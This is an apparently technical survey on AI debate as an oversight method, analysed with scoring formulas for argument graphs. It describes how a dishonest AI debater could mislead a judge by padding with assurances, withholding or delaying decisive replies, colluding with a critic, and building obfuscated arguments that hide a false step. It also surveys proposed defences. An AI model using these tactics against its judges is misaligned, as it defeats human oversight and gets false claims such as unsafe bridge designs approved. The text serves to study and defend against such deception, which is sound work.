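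Amgoud and David consider several arguments for lowering taxes. One is that it would bring better living standards for all, another that it would improve quality of life, and a third that it would bring better healthcare and social justice. They treat the first two as identical and the third as partly new. If all three have a strength of 1 and the third has a similarity of α to the others, the adjusted strengths could be 1, 0 and 1 − α. Under the h-categorizer, a target with a base score of 1 that all three attack then ends at 1/(3 − α), compared with 1/4 without the adjustment. If α is 0.5, the target ends at 0.40 instead of 0.25.

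The change requires new axioms. Amgoud and David apply monotony only to extra attackers that are dissimilar to the existing ones. They also add a principle, sensitivity to similarity, under which greater similarity among an argument's attackers never makes the argument weaker. Their framework covers only attacks and takes the similarity scores as given. In *Evaluation of Analogical Arguments by Choquet Integral*, Amgoud argues that formulas for analogical arguments should also account for redundancy among supporters and for synergy, where arguments are worth more together than apart.

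Discounting works well against literal repetition. In the bridge debate, suppose the first assurance keeps its full strength and each later one keeps only the part that is new. If the assurances are identical, they never add up to more than 0.3. If each later one has a similarity of 0.8 to the first, the dishonest debater needs 10 assurances instead of three under the sum-based formulas. At a similarity of 0.5, it needs five. But the assurances about steel grade, similar spans and deck geometry are about different things, so a reasonable measure would give them a similarity near 0 and the discount would have almost no effect.

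The restricted version of monotony also creates a new loophole, because it no longer forbids a similar attacker from helping its target. For example, a rule that divides each attacker's strength by 1 plus its total similarity to the other attackers meets all of Amgoud and David's basic conditions. Suppose the dishonest debater "concedes" that some readers may find the load table a little short, and the judge scores this as a weak version of the wind-load objection, worth 0.1. If the two objections count as identical, their strengths become 0.4 and 0.05. Their total is then 0.45, down from 0.8 for the original objection alone, which is low enough for two assurances to win. The rule should therefore not reduce the strength of the strongest argument in each group of similar ones.

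A similarity rule, which merges arguments that sound alike, hurts honest debaters most when their evidence is independent but similarly worded. Suppose three engineers check the bridge calculation separately and report, in almost the same words, that wind is missing. Three independent checks are worth more than one, but if each is worth 0.5, the rule merges them into a total of 0.5, and one false supporter at 0.6 wins.

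Munro and colleagues distinguish between dependent and independent sources when combining repeated arguments. Taking the maximum of two attackers at 0.4 gives 0.4, which suits dependent sources, while adding them gives 0.8, which suits independent ones. A similarity measure for AI debate should therefore compare the sources of claims as well as their wording. All of a debater's bare assertions come from the same system, so merging them is reasonable. Documents the debater cites may have separate origins, but the judge must be able to check that they exist.

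### Limiting the number of arguments

A limit on the number of arguments is easier to enforce than a similarity measure. The more weight the formula leaves an argument after the honest debater rebuts it, the stricter the limit has to be.

Suppose the honest debater has only the wind-load objection and can use its remaining turns to refute assurances, with each refutation having a strength of 0.99. Under quadratic energy, one refutation is enough to stop three assurances, but stopping four takes three refutations and stopping five takes five. Six assurances win even if the honest debater refutes every one. If both sides may make the same number of arguments, the honest debater can stop the assurances only if the limit is four or fewer each. The highest safe limit is three under the Euler-based formula and 417 under DF-QuAD, since each refutation under DF-QuAD removes almost all of its target's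 strength.

This favours DF-QuAD more than the simple padding count does. But it assumes that every refutation is nearly perfect and that the dishonest debater never replies to one, so real debates would need a lower limit.

A strict limit on the number of arguments hurts a debater whose case consists of many modest pieces of evidence. Under DF-QuAD, four independent objections at 0.3 have a combined strength of 0.76, which outweighs a false supporter at 0.7. With a limit of three, they reach only 0.66, which is not enough. A limit also makes debaters choose what to leave out and encourages them to pack several claims into one argument. The judge then has to give a single base score to a paragraph that contains a true claim, a vague claim and a false one. A word limit like the one Kenton and colleagues imposed on their critic discourages this packing but leaves less room for careful explanation.

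### Finding the arguments that moved the verdict

Impact measures show what the result depends on without changing the formula. The simplest kind removes an argument and recalculates. With five assurances under DF-QuAD, the root in the bridge debate scores 0.516. Removing any one assurance lowers it by 0.036, to 0.480, and removing the objection raises it by 0.40. A list of these effects would rank the honest objection far above everything else, and a reader could easily miss that the assurances decided the debate.

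More padding makes the problem harder to see. With ten assurances, the root scores 0.586, and removing any one of them lowers it by only 0.006. The verdict looks robust because removing any single argument no longer changes it, but removing all ten assurances lowers the root to 0.10. A useful test for padding therefore removes whole groups of arguments at once, such as all of one debater's arguments that the judge could not check.

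Al Anaissy and colleagues define their measures for sets of arguments in graphs that contain only attacks, and use a city council debate to study the influence of each participant as a whole. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) covers sets in graphs that also contain support.

One of Al Anaissy and colleagues' measures compares the target's strength when nobody attacks a set of arguments with its strength when the set is absent, so it shows the effect the set could have had if unrefuted rather than its actual effect. In the bridge debate under DF-QuAD, it would give a single refuted assurance an impact of 0.15, although the assurance adds only 0.0015. A judge who wants to know what produced a verdict should remove the set and leave the refutations in place.

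Their other measure uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. It averages the change each contributor makes over every order in which the contributors could join. Amgoud, Ben-Naim and Vesic (2017), in *Measuring the Intensity of Attacks in Argumentation Graphs with Shapley Value*, prove that this measure is the only one of an attack's contribution that satisfies their axioms.

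In the bridge debate with five assurances, the Shapley values under DF-QuAD are −0.40 for the objection and +0.083 for each assurance. Unlike the effects of single removals, these values add up to the actual change in the root, from 0.5 to 0.516. The five assurances together contribute 0.416, slightly more than the objection takes away. Each assurance's value still shrinks as more are added, to 0.005 with a hundred, so the judge has to add up the values for each side.

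Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, look for small changes in base scores that would reorder the arguments. The same method can test a verdict by comparing the root with an unconnected argument fixed at 0.5. With five assurances under DF-QuAD, raising the objection's base score from 0.80 to just over 0.832 changes the verdict from "true" to "false". No judge can score an objection that precisely, so the only reasonable response to such a verdict is to re-examine the arguments.

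Impact measures don't harm an honest debater until someone acts on them. If the judge distrusts verdicts that depend on many small arguments, honest cumulative cases will also suffer, because their impact values look the same as those of padding. Checking a random sample of the small arguments would be fairer, since a check should confirm true evidence and will often expose invented assurances. But a case with a small error hidden in a long chain of steps could still pass.

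### The axioms compared

| Axiom | What it blocks | What a dishonest debater can still do | What an honest debater would lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Unconnected material changing a score | Get irrelevant remarks linked to the root | Protection from unrelated quarrels |
| Neutrality | Any effect from arguments of strength 0 | Use many arguments at 0.01 | The freedom to ignore worthless claims |
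| Stability | Discounting a claim because nobody supported it | Make more assertions than the opponent can answer | Credit for expert judgement that nobody can explain |
| Equivalence | Unequal treatment of equal scores | Count a paraphrase as a new argument | Protection from a biased formula |
| Strict monotony | Ignoring or penalising extra evidence | Win by padding | Full credit for cumulative evidence |
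| Strict reinforcement | Stronger evidence having no more effect than weaker evidence | Gain from any inflated base score | A reward for improving an argument |
| Resilience | One rebuttal erasing an argument completely | Keep some credit for refuted arguments | Protection from false rebuttals that the judge believes |
| Weakening | A root keeping its base score when stronger attackers match all its supporters | Produce more supporters than the opponent has objections | A guaranteed defence against padding |
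| Quality precedence | Padding with weak arguments | Win with one inflated score | Protection from being outnumbered |
| Cardinality precedence | One strong argument outweighing several weak ones | Win with two feeble arguments | Very little |

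## Whether debaters gain by withholding or timing arguments

The axioms apply to a finished graph. Monotony, for example, compares a claim's strength with and without a particular supporting argument, but a debater who knows of that argument decides whether to add it to the graph. A formula can therefore satisfy every axiom and still give a high score to the claim that the bridge is safe, because a debater withheld the decisive argument against it. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, pointed out that theories of argument evaluation take the arguments as given, and studied which arguments self-interested participants would choose to submit.

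The main concept here, strategy-proofness, comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for auctions, votes and other settings where people pursue their own interests. A procedure is **strategy-proof** if no participant can do better by hiding or misreporting what they know, whatever the other participants do.

### When revealing everything is optimal

In Rahwan and Larson's approach, called argumentation mechanism design, each participant knows some of the possible arguments. Everyone submits arguments at the same time, and a rule called grounded semantics determines which are accepted. The rule depends only on which arguments attack which, and it gives no scores. It accepts every argument that no argument attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, then repeats this on the remaining arguments. If every remaining argument has an attacker among them, it accepts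 none of them.

Whether participants gain by hiding arguments depends on what they want. Rahwan and Larson assumed that each wants to get as many of its own arguments accepted as possible, like a politician who loses face with every rejected argument. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, assumed instead that each cares about a single "focal" argument. This is closer to AI debate, where the defender cares only about the root claim. Both papers start by assuming a verifier who expels anyone caught making up an argument, so participants can hide arguments but not invent them.

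Hiding can still pay. Their example contains a chain of four arguments, each of which attacks the next. In the bridge debate, the chain could be:

1. The appendix describes a different bridge.
2. The appendix includes wind load.
3. The calculation omits wind load.
4. The bridge design meets the load standard.

Suppose the honest debater knows only argument 3, that the calculation omits wind load, and the dishonest debater knows the other three. If both submit everything they know, grounded semantics accepts 1, rejects 2, accepts 3 and rejects the root claim. If the dishonest debater withholds 1, that the appendix describes a different bridge, grounded semantics accepts 2, rejects 3 and accepts the root claim. The dishonest debater wins without inventing anything, since the appendix does include a wind load.

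Rahwan and colleagues prove that the procedure is strategy-proof exactly when hiding arguments never turns a loss into a win. That is, if a participant's focal argument fails when they submit everything they know, it must also fail when they submit any part of it, whatever the others submit. This nearly restates the definition, and Rahwan and colleagues admit that it is difficult to apply. They also give a condition that one can check on the graph, which is that no participant knows an argument that attacks their own focal argument, either directly or indirectly through a path with an odd number of attacks. The fact about the different bridge is three attacks away from the root claim, so the dishonest debater violates this condition.

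The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the dishonest debater had another, unanswerable reply to the wind-load objection, it could reveal the fact about the appendix and still win. For participants who want as many accepted arguments as possible, Rahwan and Larson require that none of a participant's arguments directly or indirectly attack each other. This condition isn't necessary either, though they present it as both necessary and sufficient. If the only two arguments belong to one participant and one attacks the other, that participant gets exactly one accepted whether they submit both or only one.

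These theorems cover a debater who wants an argument accepted, but the critic in an AI debate wants one rejected. In a graph without loops, the same reasoning applies with the goal reversed, so the critic should reveal everything if none of its arguments is an even number of attacks away from the root claim.

In both cases, the guarantee holds only if the debater knows nothing that hurts its own case. An honest debater may meet this condition, but the guarantee is most needed for a dishonest debater who knows why its answer is false, and that debater does not meet it. The main protection is then that the opponent may know the same thing. If the honest debater also knows that the appendix describes a different bridge, it will submit that argument itself, and the dishonest debater gains nothing by hiding it. Two copies of one model with access to the same documents are more likely to share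 this knowledge than two different models.

Without the verifier, the theorem of Rahwan and colleagues also requires that none of the arguments a participant lacks would defend their focal argument, directly or indirectly. An AI debate will almost never meet this condition, because a debater can nearly always think of a claim that would help its case if it were true. A judge can act as the verifier only for the claims it can check.

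Honesty is harder to guarantee when arguments attack each other in loops. Pan, Larson and Rahwan's *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics* studies a more permissive rule that can produce several acceptable outcomes, and the procedure picks one at random. The earlier results still hold on graphs without loops. On one graph with loops, a participant raises its chance of winning from 1/3 to 1/2 by hiding an argument that does not attack its focal argument, even indirectly.

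### Hiding arguments from a scoring formula

Nobody appears to have published a strategy-proofness theorem for gradual semantics. Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025), in *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, define lying, bluffing and concealing for dialogues that use gradual scores, but they do not work out when any of these benefits the debater who uses it.

When every argument has only one path to the root claim and both debaters submit their arguments all at once, the axioms already covered determine which arguments a debater should withhold. By monotony and reinforcement, an argument never lowers the root's strength if its path contains an even number of attacks, and never raises it if the number is odd. The opponent's replies can at worst reduce an argument's strength to 0, where, by neutrality, it has no effect. Whatever the other side submits, the defender can therefore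 do no better than to submit every even-attack argument it knows and withhold the odd ones, and the critic can do no better than to submit the odd ones and withhold the even ones.

DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and the Euler-based formula all satisfy these axioms, so under all three, disclosure is guaranteed to be optimal only for a debater who knows nothing harmful to its own side. Withholding an argument can change the score a lot. In the bridge debate with one assurance, suppose the statement that the appendix includes wind load has a base score of 0.9, as does the reply that the appendix describes a different bridge. Under DF-QuAD, the root's final score is 0.29 if the dishonest debater reveals that reply and 0.61 if it doesn't.

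Monotony seems more desirable here than it did for padding, because it lets an honest debater submit all its favourable evidence without lowering its score. A formula that averages supporters can give even an honest debater a reason to hide some of that evidence.

In more complicated graphs, an argument can both help and harm the same side. The statement "the load table is out of date" weakens both the objection that the table omits wind and any assurance that relies on the table. Whether the dishonest debater should submit it depends on what the honest debater submits, so there may be no strategy that is best in every case.

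### Saving an argument for the last turn

The final score does not depend on the order in which the debaters spoke, as long as the order does not change the graph. Timing matters because it determines what the opponent has a chance to answer. With the same scores as before, the bridge debate could go like this under DF-QuAD:

| Argument added | Root's strength | Verdict if the debate stops here |
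|---|---|---|
| An assurance | 0.65 | true |
| The calculation omits wind load | 0.25 | false |
| The appendix includes wind load | 0.61 | true |
| The appendix describes a different bridge | 0.29 | false |

In *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*, Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026) call this kind of repeated crossing "oscillation". They prove that it cannot happen if new arguments never attack or support existing ones, but a debate under that restriction would contain no objections. They consider more general guarantees hard to establish analytically.

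The dishonest debater should therefore save its statement about the appendix for the last turn. Forbidding new topics in the last turn would not prevent this, because the statement replies to an objection. A better safeguard is to let the debate continue until neither side has anything to add, although this conflicts with any limit on length.

Maher (2016), in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, studies a game in which two players with private arguments take turns adding any number of them. A player loses if it cannot end its turn with the outcome it wants, for example that grounded semantics accepts the root claim. No one can take back an argument.

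In *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, Maher (2020) proves that a player never does better by adding unnecessary arguments to a move than by leaving them out. The player can add them later if they become necessary, whereas adding them early may undermine the player's own later arguments. This result does not carry over to a scored debate with a fixed number of turns, where an extra supporting argument can raise the final score and there may be no later turn in which to add it.

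Maher also shows that two plausible rules of debate can hurt the player with the better case. The first limits players to one argument per turn. In his example, the opponent defeats two of a player's defences with one argument. The player has the two arguments needed to recover but can use only one, and loses. The second rule requires players to use the fewest arguments that achieve their aim. A player may then have to make one reply that the opponent can refute, when two separate replies would have won.

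### Collusion and espionage

Players in Maher's game can cheat by violating the privacy of their arguments. In espionage, one player secretly learns what the other could say. In collusion, the two agree on a winner and plan a debate that looks genuine. For example, a colluding critic in the bridge debate could object that the load table omits wind and needlessly add that load tables are unreliable, which would later undermine its own best evidence.

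Maher calls a game resistant to corruption if exploiting these violations is computationally harder than playing honestly. Under grounded semantics, the problems compare as follows:

| Problem | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a move that achieves the player's aim this turn | NP-complete |
| Find a sequence of legal moves by which colluding players reach the agreed result | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
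| Use knowledge of the opponent's arguments to find a strategy that always wins | PSPACE-complete |

Computer scientists generally believe that each of these classes contains harder problems than the one above it. Resistance therefore means that cheating can require more computation in the worst case, but cheating may still be possible, and even easy in a typical debate. With ten arguments per side, there are only about a million sets of arguments that could have been presented, and a computer can solve all three problems by working backwards from the end of the debate.

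Even this kind of resistance depends on the rule for accepting arguments. Maher found that under stable semantics, which can produce several consistent outcomes, planning a collusion is sometimes no harder than choosing an ordinary move. In the 2020 paper, he restores resistance by forbidding unnecessary arguments, which would rule out the critic's remark about load tables. But he also gives a game in which a player must choose between a winning reply and a losing one. A colluding player can pick the losing reply, and no auditor can object, because an honest player who didn't know the opponent's arguments might have picked it too.

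Withholding arguments is a more serious problem for AI debate than the complexity results suggest. A critic that wants a bridge design to pass can raise a plausible but weak objection and never mention the danger from wind. A debater may not need to spy to learn its opponent's arguments in advance, since it can often predict what a copy of itself will say.

### Simulated debates with scores

*Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet, 2022) simulates debates between agents under the h-categorizer, the attack-only formula that adds up attackers' strengths. Each debate had seven agents and a tree of 20 arguments where every link was an attack. Each agent knew a random selection of the arguments, and its opinion was the score the formula gave the main claim using only those arguments.

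The debate starts with only the main claim, which has a score of 1. In each round, every agent can add one argument that attacks the claim or an earlier argument. If the public score is far from an agent's opinion, the agent picks at random among arguments that would bring it closer. If the score is within the agent's "comfort zone", the agent adds only arguments that would keep it there. Agents can also learn arguments from each other and change their opinions, and they are more likely to learn arguments that moved the score toward their opinion. The debate ends when no agent wants to add an argument.

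Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues tested six expectations, running 1,000 debates for each. They then repeated the tests with a version in which agents also vote on arguments.

| Quantities compared | Correlation without votes | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of learning, and distance of the result from the agents' pooled view | −0.55 | −0.06 |
| Width of the comfort zone, and number of satisfied agents | 0.68 | 0.60 |
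| Probability of learning, and average dissatisfaction | −0.70 | −0.53 |
| Number of identical agents, and their dissatisfaction | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| Number of arguments an agent knows at the start, and its dissatisfaction | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Probability of learning, and spread of final opinions | −0.67 | −0.62 |

Agents vote for arguments they know and have accepted into their own view, and against the rest. If an argument has v⁺ votes for and v⁻ votes against, its base score is

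w = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.5 × (v⁺ − v⁻)/(v⁺ + v⁻)))

A unanimous vote against an argument leaves it at 0.076, and a unanimous vote for it gives it 0.924. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues chose a rule that never reaches 0 so that trolls could not erase an argument by voting it down. The rule would also help a dishonest debater, because many rejected arguments could together outweigh a strong one. In the bridge debate, if the objection stays at 0.8, 11 unanimously rejected assurances would outweigh it under quadratic energy, and 21 would under DF-QuAD.

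Voting creates another opportunity for manipulation. In *Pareto Optimality and Strategy-Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation*, Awad, Caminada and colleagues (2017) studied groups whose members each evaluate the same fixed graph. They found that three rules for combining the evaluations are mostly not strategy-proof. With two opposed debaters, voting is useless anyway, because each would vote for its own arguments and against the other's, so every argument would score 0.5.

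### Two debaters with opposed goals

The simulated agents are more forthcoming than debaters assigned to opposite sides would be. An agent whose own score for a claim is 0.5 will attack the claim while the public score is 1, even if it knows good defences. A debater rewarded only for winning wants the public score as high or as low as possible, so it never has a reason to submit an argument that helps the other side. The results about learning and comfort zones don't carry over to such debaters, because a debater's assigned side stays the same whatever it learns.

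The advantage of knowing more arguments probably carries over, and it helps whichever side knows more. The weak effect of identical agents should too, as long as the graph counts a repeated argument only once. But Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues did not compare agents who withhold arguments with agents who reveal everything, so their results do not test strategy-proofness.

All these models also assume that the participants agree on which argument attacks which. Pan and colleagues state this explicitly, as do Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues. In an AI debate, the debaters dispute this too. The dishonest debater could accept that the calculation omits wind load but insist that the load standard covers only traffic. If whoever builds the graph then removes the arrow from the objection to the root claim, the root's score rises from 0.10 back to 0.5 under DF-QuAD, and the bridge passes even though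 the dishonest debater has hidden no arguments and added no assurances.

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Choosing the Lens*, study this kind of manipulation under accept-or-reject rules. In their model, each argument belongs to a perspective, such as performance, reliability or cost, and a participant can influence which perspectives count. If a perspective does not count, attacks by its arguments fail and the model reverses them. In one example, the target argument loses under every ranking of the perspectives when all of them count. It wins under one ranking when its own perspective is ignored, because its most damaging attacker shares that perspective and the attack fails.

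Deciding whether such a manipulation exists is NP-complete under grounded semantics, but this again shows only that the problem is hard in the worst case. Sadowski and Chudziak's model also allows for mandatory perspectives, which participants cannot switch off. In the bridge example, whoever sets up the debate could decide in advance that any load missing from the calculation counts as an attack on the root claim.

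## Long arguments whose false step nobody can find

So far the honest debater in the bridge debate has known exactly what is wrong. Suppose instead that it knows only that a scale model of the bridge failed in a wind tunnel, and the dishonest debater presents a thousand-step design calculation. At least one step must be false, but neither debater can find it, and every step the judge checks is correct.

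Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call such arguments obfuscated arguments. They had people debate physics questions before judges who knew less physics, and they changed the rules when debaters found ways to exploit them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited them, so a new rule let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. Barnes and Christiano found no rule that fixed obfuscated arguments, which they could apparently construct for every physics question they studied.

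### How to hide a flaw from everyone

A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a false step without knowing which step is false. To defend a false claim F, it picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts A and "A implies F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The debater then splits each assertion in two, using a new statement each time. To defend A, for example, it picks B and asserts "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". There are now four assertions, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and an opponent who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one.

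Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large product of two primes. A quick test proves that it has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but cannot say which without learning something about the factors that nobody knows how to compute. Barnes and Christiano do not think this case would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. In the physics debates, they saw no comparable way to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

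Distrusting all long arguments would not work, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano expanded two honest arguments less than halfway, and each already contained 20 to 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable.

An expert can be sure of an answer and still be unable to find the flaw in an argument against it. Experts often rely on concepts and instincts built up over many problems, and an argument that a layperson can check step by step may have a completely different structure. In that case, the expert's knowledge doesn't help locate the false step.

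### Small errors in many scores

If exactly one of fifty claims is false and nobody knows which, each has a 0.98 chance of being true. A judge who accepts all fifty overrates each by only 0.02, but the errors add up to 1.0, the same as the error from accepting one claim known to be false.

The table shows how errors of this size affect a scoring formula. In both columns the root claim's final score should be 0.50, but the judge overrates each of fifty supporting subclaims by 0.02. These figures are calculations from the formulas, not experimental results.

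| Formula | Worthless subclaims rated 0.02, no opposition | Subclaims worth 0.30 rated 0.32, against fifty objections at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic energy | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Euler-based | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| DF-QuAD | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| CRC | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Under quadratic energy, the summed support rises by 1.0 in both cases, which raises the root's score from 0.50 to 0.75. If the support had really been 0.5 less than the attack, the same errors would have raised the score from 0.40 to 0.60 and reversed the verdict.

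DF-QuAD does worst in the first column and best in the second, where the combined support is already almost 1, so small errors barely change it. Refuting a few of the subclaims also barely changes it, as with the 20 premises drawn as separate supporters.

A **Lipschitz bound** measures this kind of sensitivity. A formula has a bound of K if errors of at most ε in the supporters' strengths can move the root by at most K × ε. For a root that starts at 0.5 and has n supporters, the smallest valid K is about 0.32n under quadratic energy, 0.19n under the Euler-based formula and 0.5n under DF-QuAD. With fifty supporters, K is about 16, 9 and 25 respectively. Errors can also grow from one layer of the graph to the next. Under quadratic energy, if every argument starts at 0.5 and has ten supporters, K is 3.2 for one layer and about 10 for two.

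None of the twelve principles limits K. Suppose quadratic energy is changed so that E, the difference between support and attack, is multiplied by 100 before the influence step. If all base scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, the new formula still satisfies all twelve principles, because they constrain the direction in which a score moves and keep it from reaching 0 or 1, but don't limit how steeply it moves. Yet overrating a single supporter by 0.01 can now raise a balanced root from 0.50 to 0.75.

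Inertia, the thirteenth principle, lets a new supporter raise a claim's score by at most half the remaining distance to 1, but even a very weak supporter may raise it by nearly that much. Potyka and Booth's relative conservativeness comes closer to what a judge needs, and it explains CRC's small errors in the first column. It is not a general solution, because CRC still raises the root from 0.10 to 0.33 when fifty worthless assurances rated 0.02 are set against the wind-load objection at 0.8.

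Representing the fifty steps as one linked set, as an argument of this kind requires, doesn't solve the problem either. If each step scores 0.98, multiplying the fifty scores gives 0.36. But if we know that exactly one step is false, the chance that all fifty are true is 0. Even perfectly accurate scores for the individual steps therefore give the wrong answer, because a gradual semantics takes one number per argument and can't express "one of these is false, but I can't tell which". Barnes and Christiano had the same problem when they scored debaters' probabilities. They let the honest debater say that one claim has a 50% chance of being true and that a second claim has no chance of being true if the first is.

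### Writing out every step

Some debate protocols deal with obfuscated arguments by changing what the debaters must provide and what they are rewarded for. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced *doubly-efficient debate*, in which one debater writes out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The other debater points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

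An honest opponent can find the false step because it can carry out the same procedure and compare results. This takes roughly as much computation as solving the problem honestly, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. When human judgements are consistent, the number of judgements needed to decide the debate doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

The protocol also has a version for judgements people disagree about. In one example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of human raters would see a clear flaw in that study. If the opponent disputes the estimate, raters examine the study, and the model wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

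Small errors could still accumulate across such judgements, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume a Lipschitz bound on the whole procedure. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most ε, the probability that the procedure ends in "yes" must change by less than K × ε. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². For a procedure with T steps, K can be as large as roughly T, and the protocol saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. The constants in the proof are so large that, even with K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step. The theorem is useful for showing how the number of judgements grows, but not for estimating how many would be needed in practice.

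*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a transcript the judge has to read. If a logical circuit with a million gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits, because the opponent's message identifies one gate and the judge checks that gate's output against its two inputs. But this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find a false step, so it doesn't address obfuscation.

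Doubly-efficient debate addresses this problem, but someone has to write the full argument. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting why every part works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

### Paying for accurate doubts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of debate that, like the original proposal, lets the debaters leave most of the argument unwritten. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true, without having to find the false one.

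A debate with d levels of subclaims proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers the question "yes" or "no", and the estimator gives a probability p that the right answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether p is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution for the subclaims, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false.
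4. A trusted random process draws one combination from this distribution. A fixed rule works out whether the original claim would be true if those answers were correct.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, ideally one where it thinks the estimator is most wrong. The estimator's probability for that subclaim becomes the new p, and steps 2 to 5 repeat one level down.
6. At the bottom, the prover again says whether p is too high or too low, and a person judges the final subclaim.

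The payoffs add up to zero, so whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. At level k, counting down from d to 1, the prover receives

rᵏ × a × (m − p)

Here a is +1 if the prover said p was too low, −1 if it said too high and 0 if it said about right. The value m is 1 if the drawn answers make the current claim true and 0 otherwise. At the bottom of the debate, the prover receives a × (h − p), where h is 1 or 0 according to the human judgement. The prover also gets an opening reward of rᵈ⁺¹ if its answer matches a random "yes" or "no" drawn with the estimator's first probability. The factor r is at most 1, so payoffs grow as the debate goes deeper.

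Suppose a dishonest prover defends the bridge with fifty subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, the opponent would have to challenge one subclaim, with a 2% chance of picking the false one. Here the estimator assigns the root claim a probability of 0 and gives each subclaim an equal chance of being the only false one. The opening reward is 0, and so is the reward from the consistency check, because every combination the random process can draw makes the root claim false, as the estimator predicted. Each subclaim therefore has a 0.98 probability of being true. If the prover picks one and claims that 0.98 is too low, it gains 0.02 in 98% of cases and loses 0.98 in the other 2%, for an average of 0.

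Suppose the prover is honest and the estimator falsely gives a true claim a low probability. The estimator can admit that the subclaims are true, but then its answers are inconsistent and the prover earns a reward. Or it can also lie about at least one subclaim, which moves the dispute down a level, where the payoffs are larger. If it keeps lying, human judgement at the bottom level exposes it.

### What the theorem guarantees

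The main theorem has two parts. The first protects an honest prover who can correctly answer every subclaim it raises and whose argument meets a condition called ρ-stability. Such a prover has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does, with r set to 1/ρ. The second part limits a dishonest prover. For any strategy the prover uses, there is an estimator that holds its average payoff across questions to at most

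(share of questions answered correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a small error that more computation can reduce. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, for example, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, and one that is right on 80% of questions earns at most 0.8/256 plus η. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can, the prover will answer almost all questions correctly.

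This estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims considered at a time. This term is 64 for two subclaims and about 10⁴⁵ for fifty, so a real debate would have to split each claim into a small group of subclaims and then split those again.

An earlier version of the paper contained an error in the main theorem because of how it defined stability. The corrected version of July 2026 credits three new co-authors, Chen, Li and Xun, with finding and fixing it.

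### Two meanings of stability

**ρ-stability** limits how much errors about subclaims can affect the claim above them. If the probability of a wrong answer to each subclaim is at most ε, the probability of a wrong answer to the claim must be at most ρ × ε, however the errors depend on one another. ρ-stability is unrelated to the axiom called stability, which requires an argument without supporters or attackers to keep its base score.

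Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of the claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of studies support it, a sixth of all studies would have to stop supporting it before the majority disappeared. That is a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is about 4, whether there are 60 studies or 6,000.

An argument is dangerous when any one of many separate errors would be fatal to it. A chain of fifty steps that all have to be true has a ρ of 50, so errors of 0.02 per step can add up to certain failure, as in the obfuscated bridge calculation. A claim that depends on a single fact has a ρ of only 1, because it is wrong no more often than that fact is.

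A formula can have either kind of stability without the other. Quadratic energy with E multiplied by 100 satisfies the axiom but is extremely sensitive to errors. A formula that gives every argument a score of 0.5 is unaffected by errors but violates the axiom.

The theorem needs ρ-stability only to protect honest provers. Without it, an estimator can defeat true arguments as well as false ones, because the protocol cannot tell them apart. The prover needs only one stable way of splitting the problem, but some true claims may not have one that it can find. This is a clear concern for mathematical proofs. If every claim in a proof depends on all q of its subclaims, then ρ equals q, and the protocol loses its advantage over picking subclaims at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and using prover-estimator debate for claims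 that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments partly by rejecting honest arguments that look the same. That seems right if approving a false claim is much worse than rejecting a true one, as it would be when judging whether a bridge is safe.

### Can axioms and payoffs work together?

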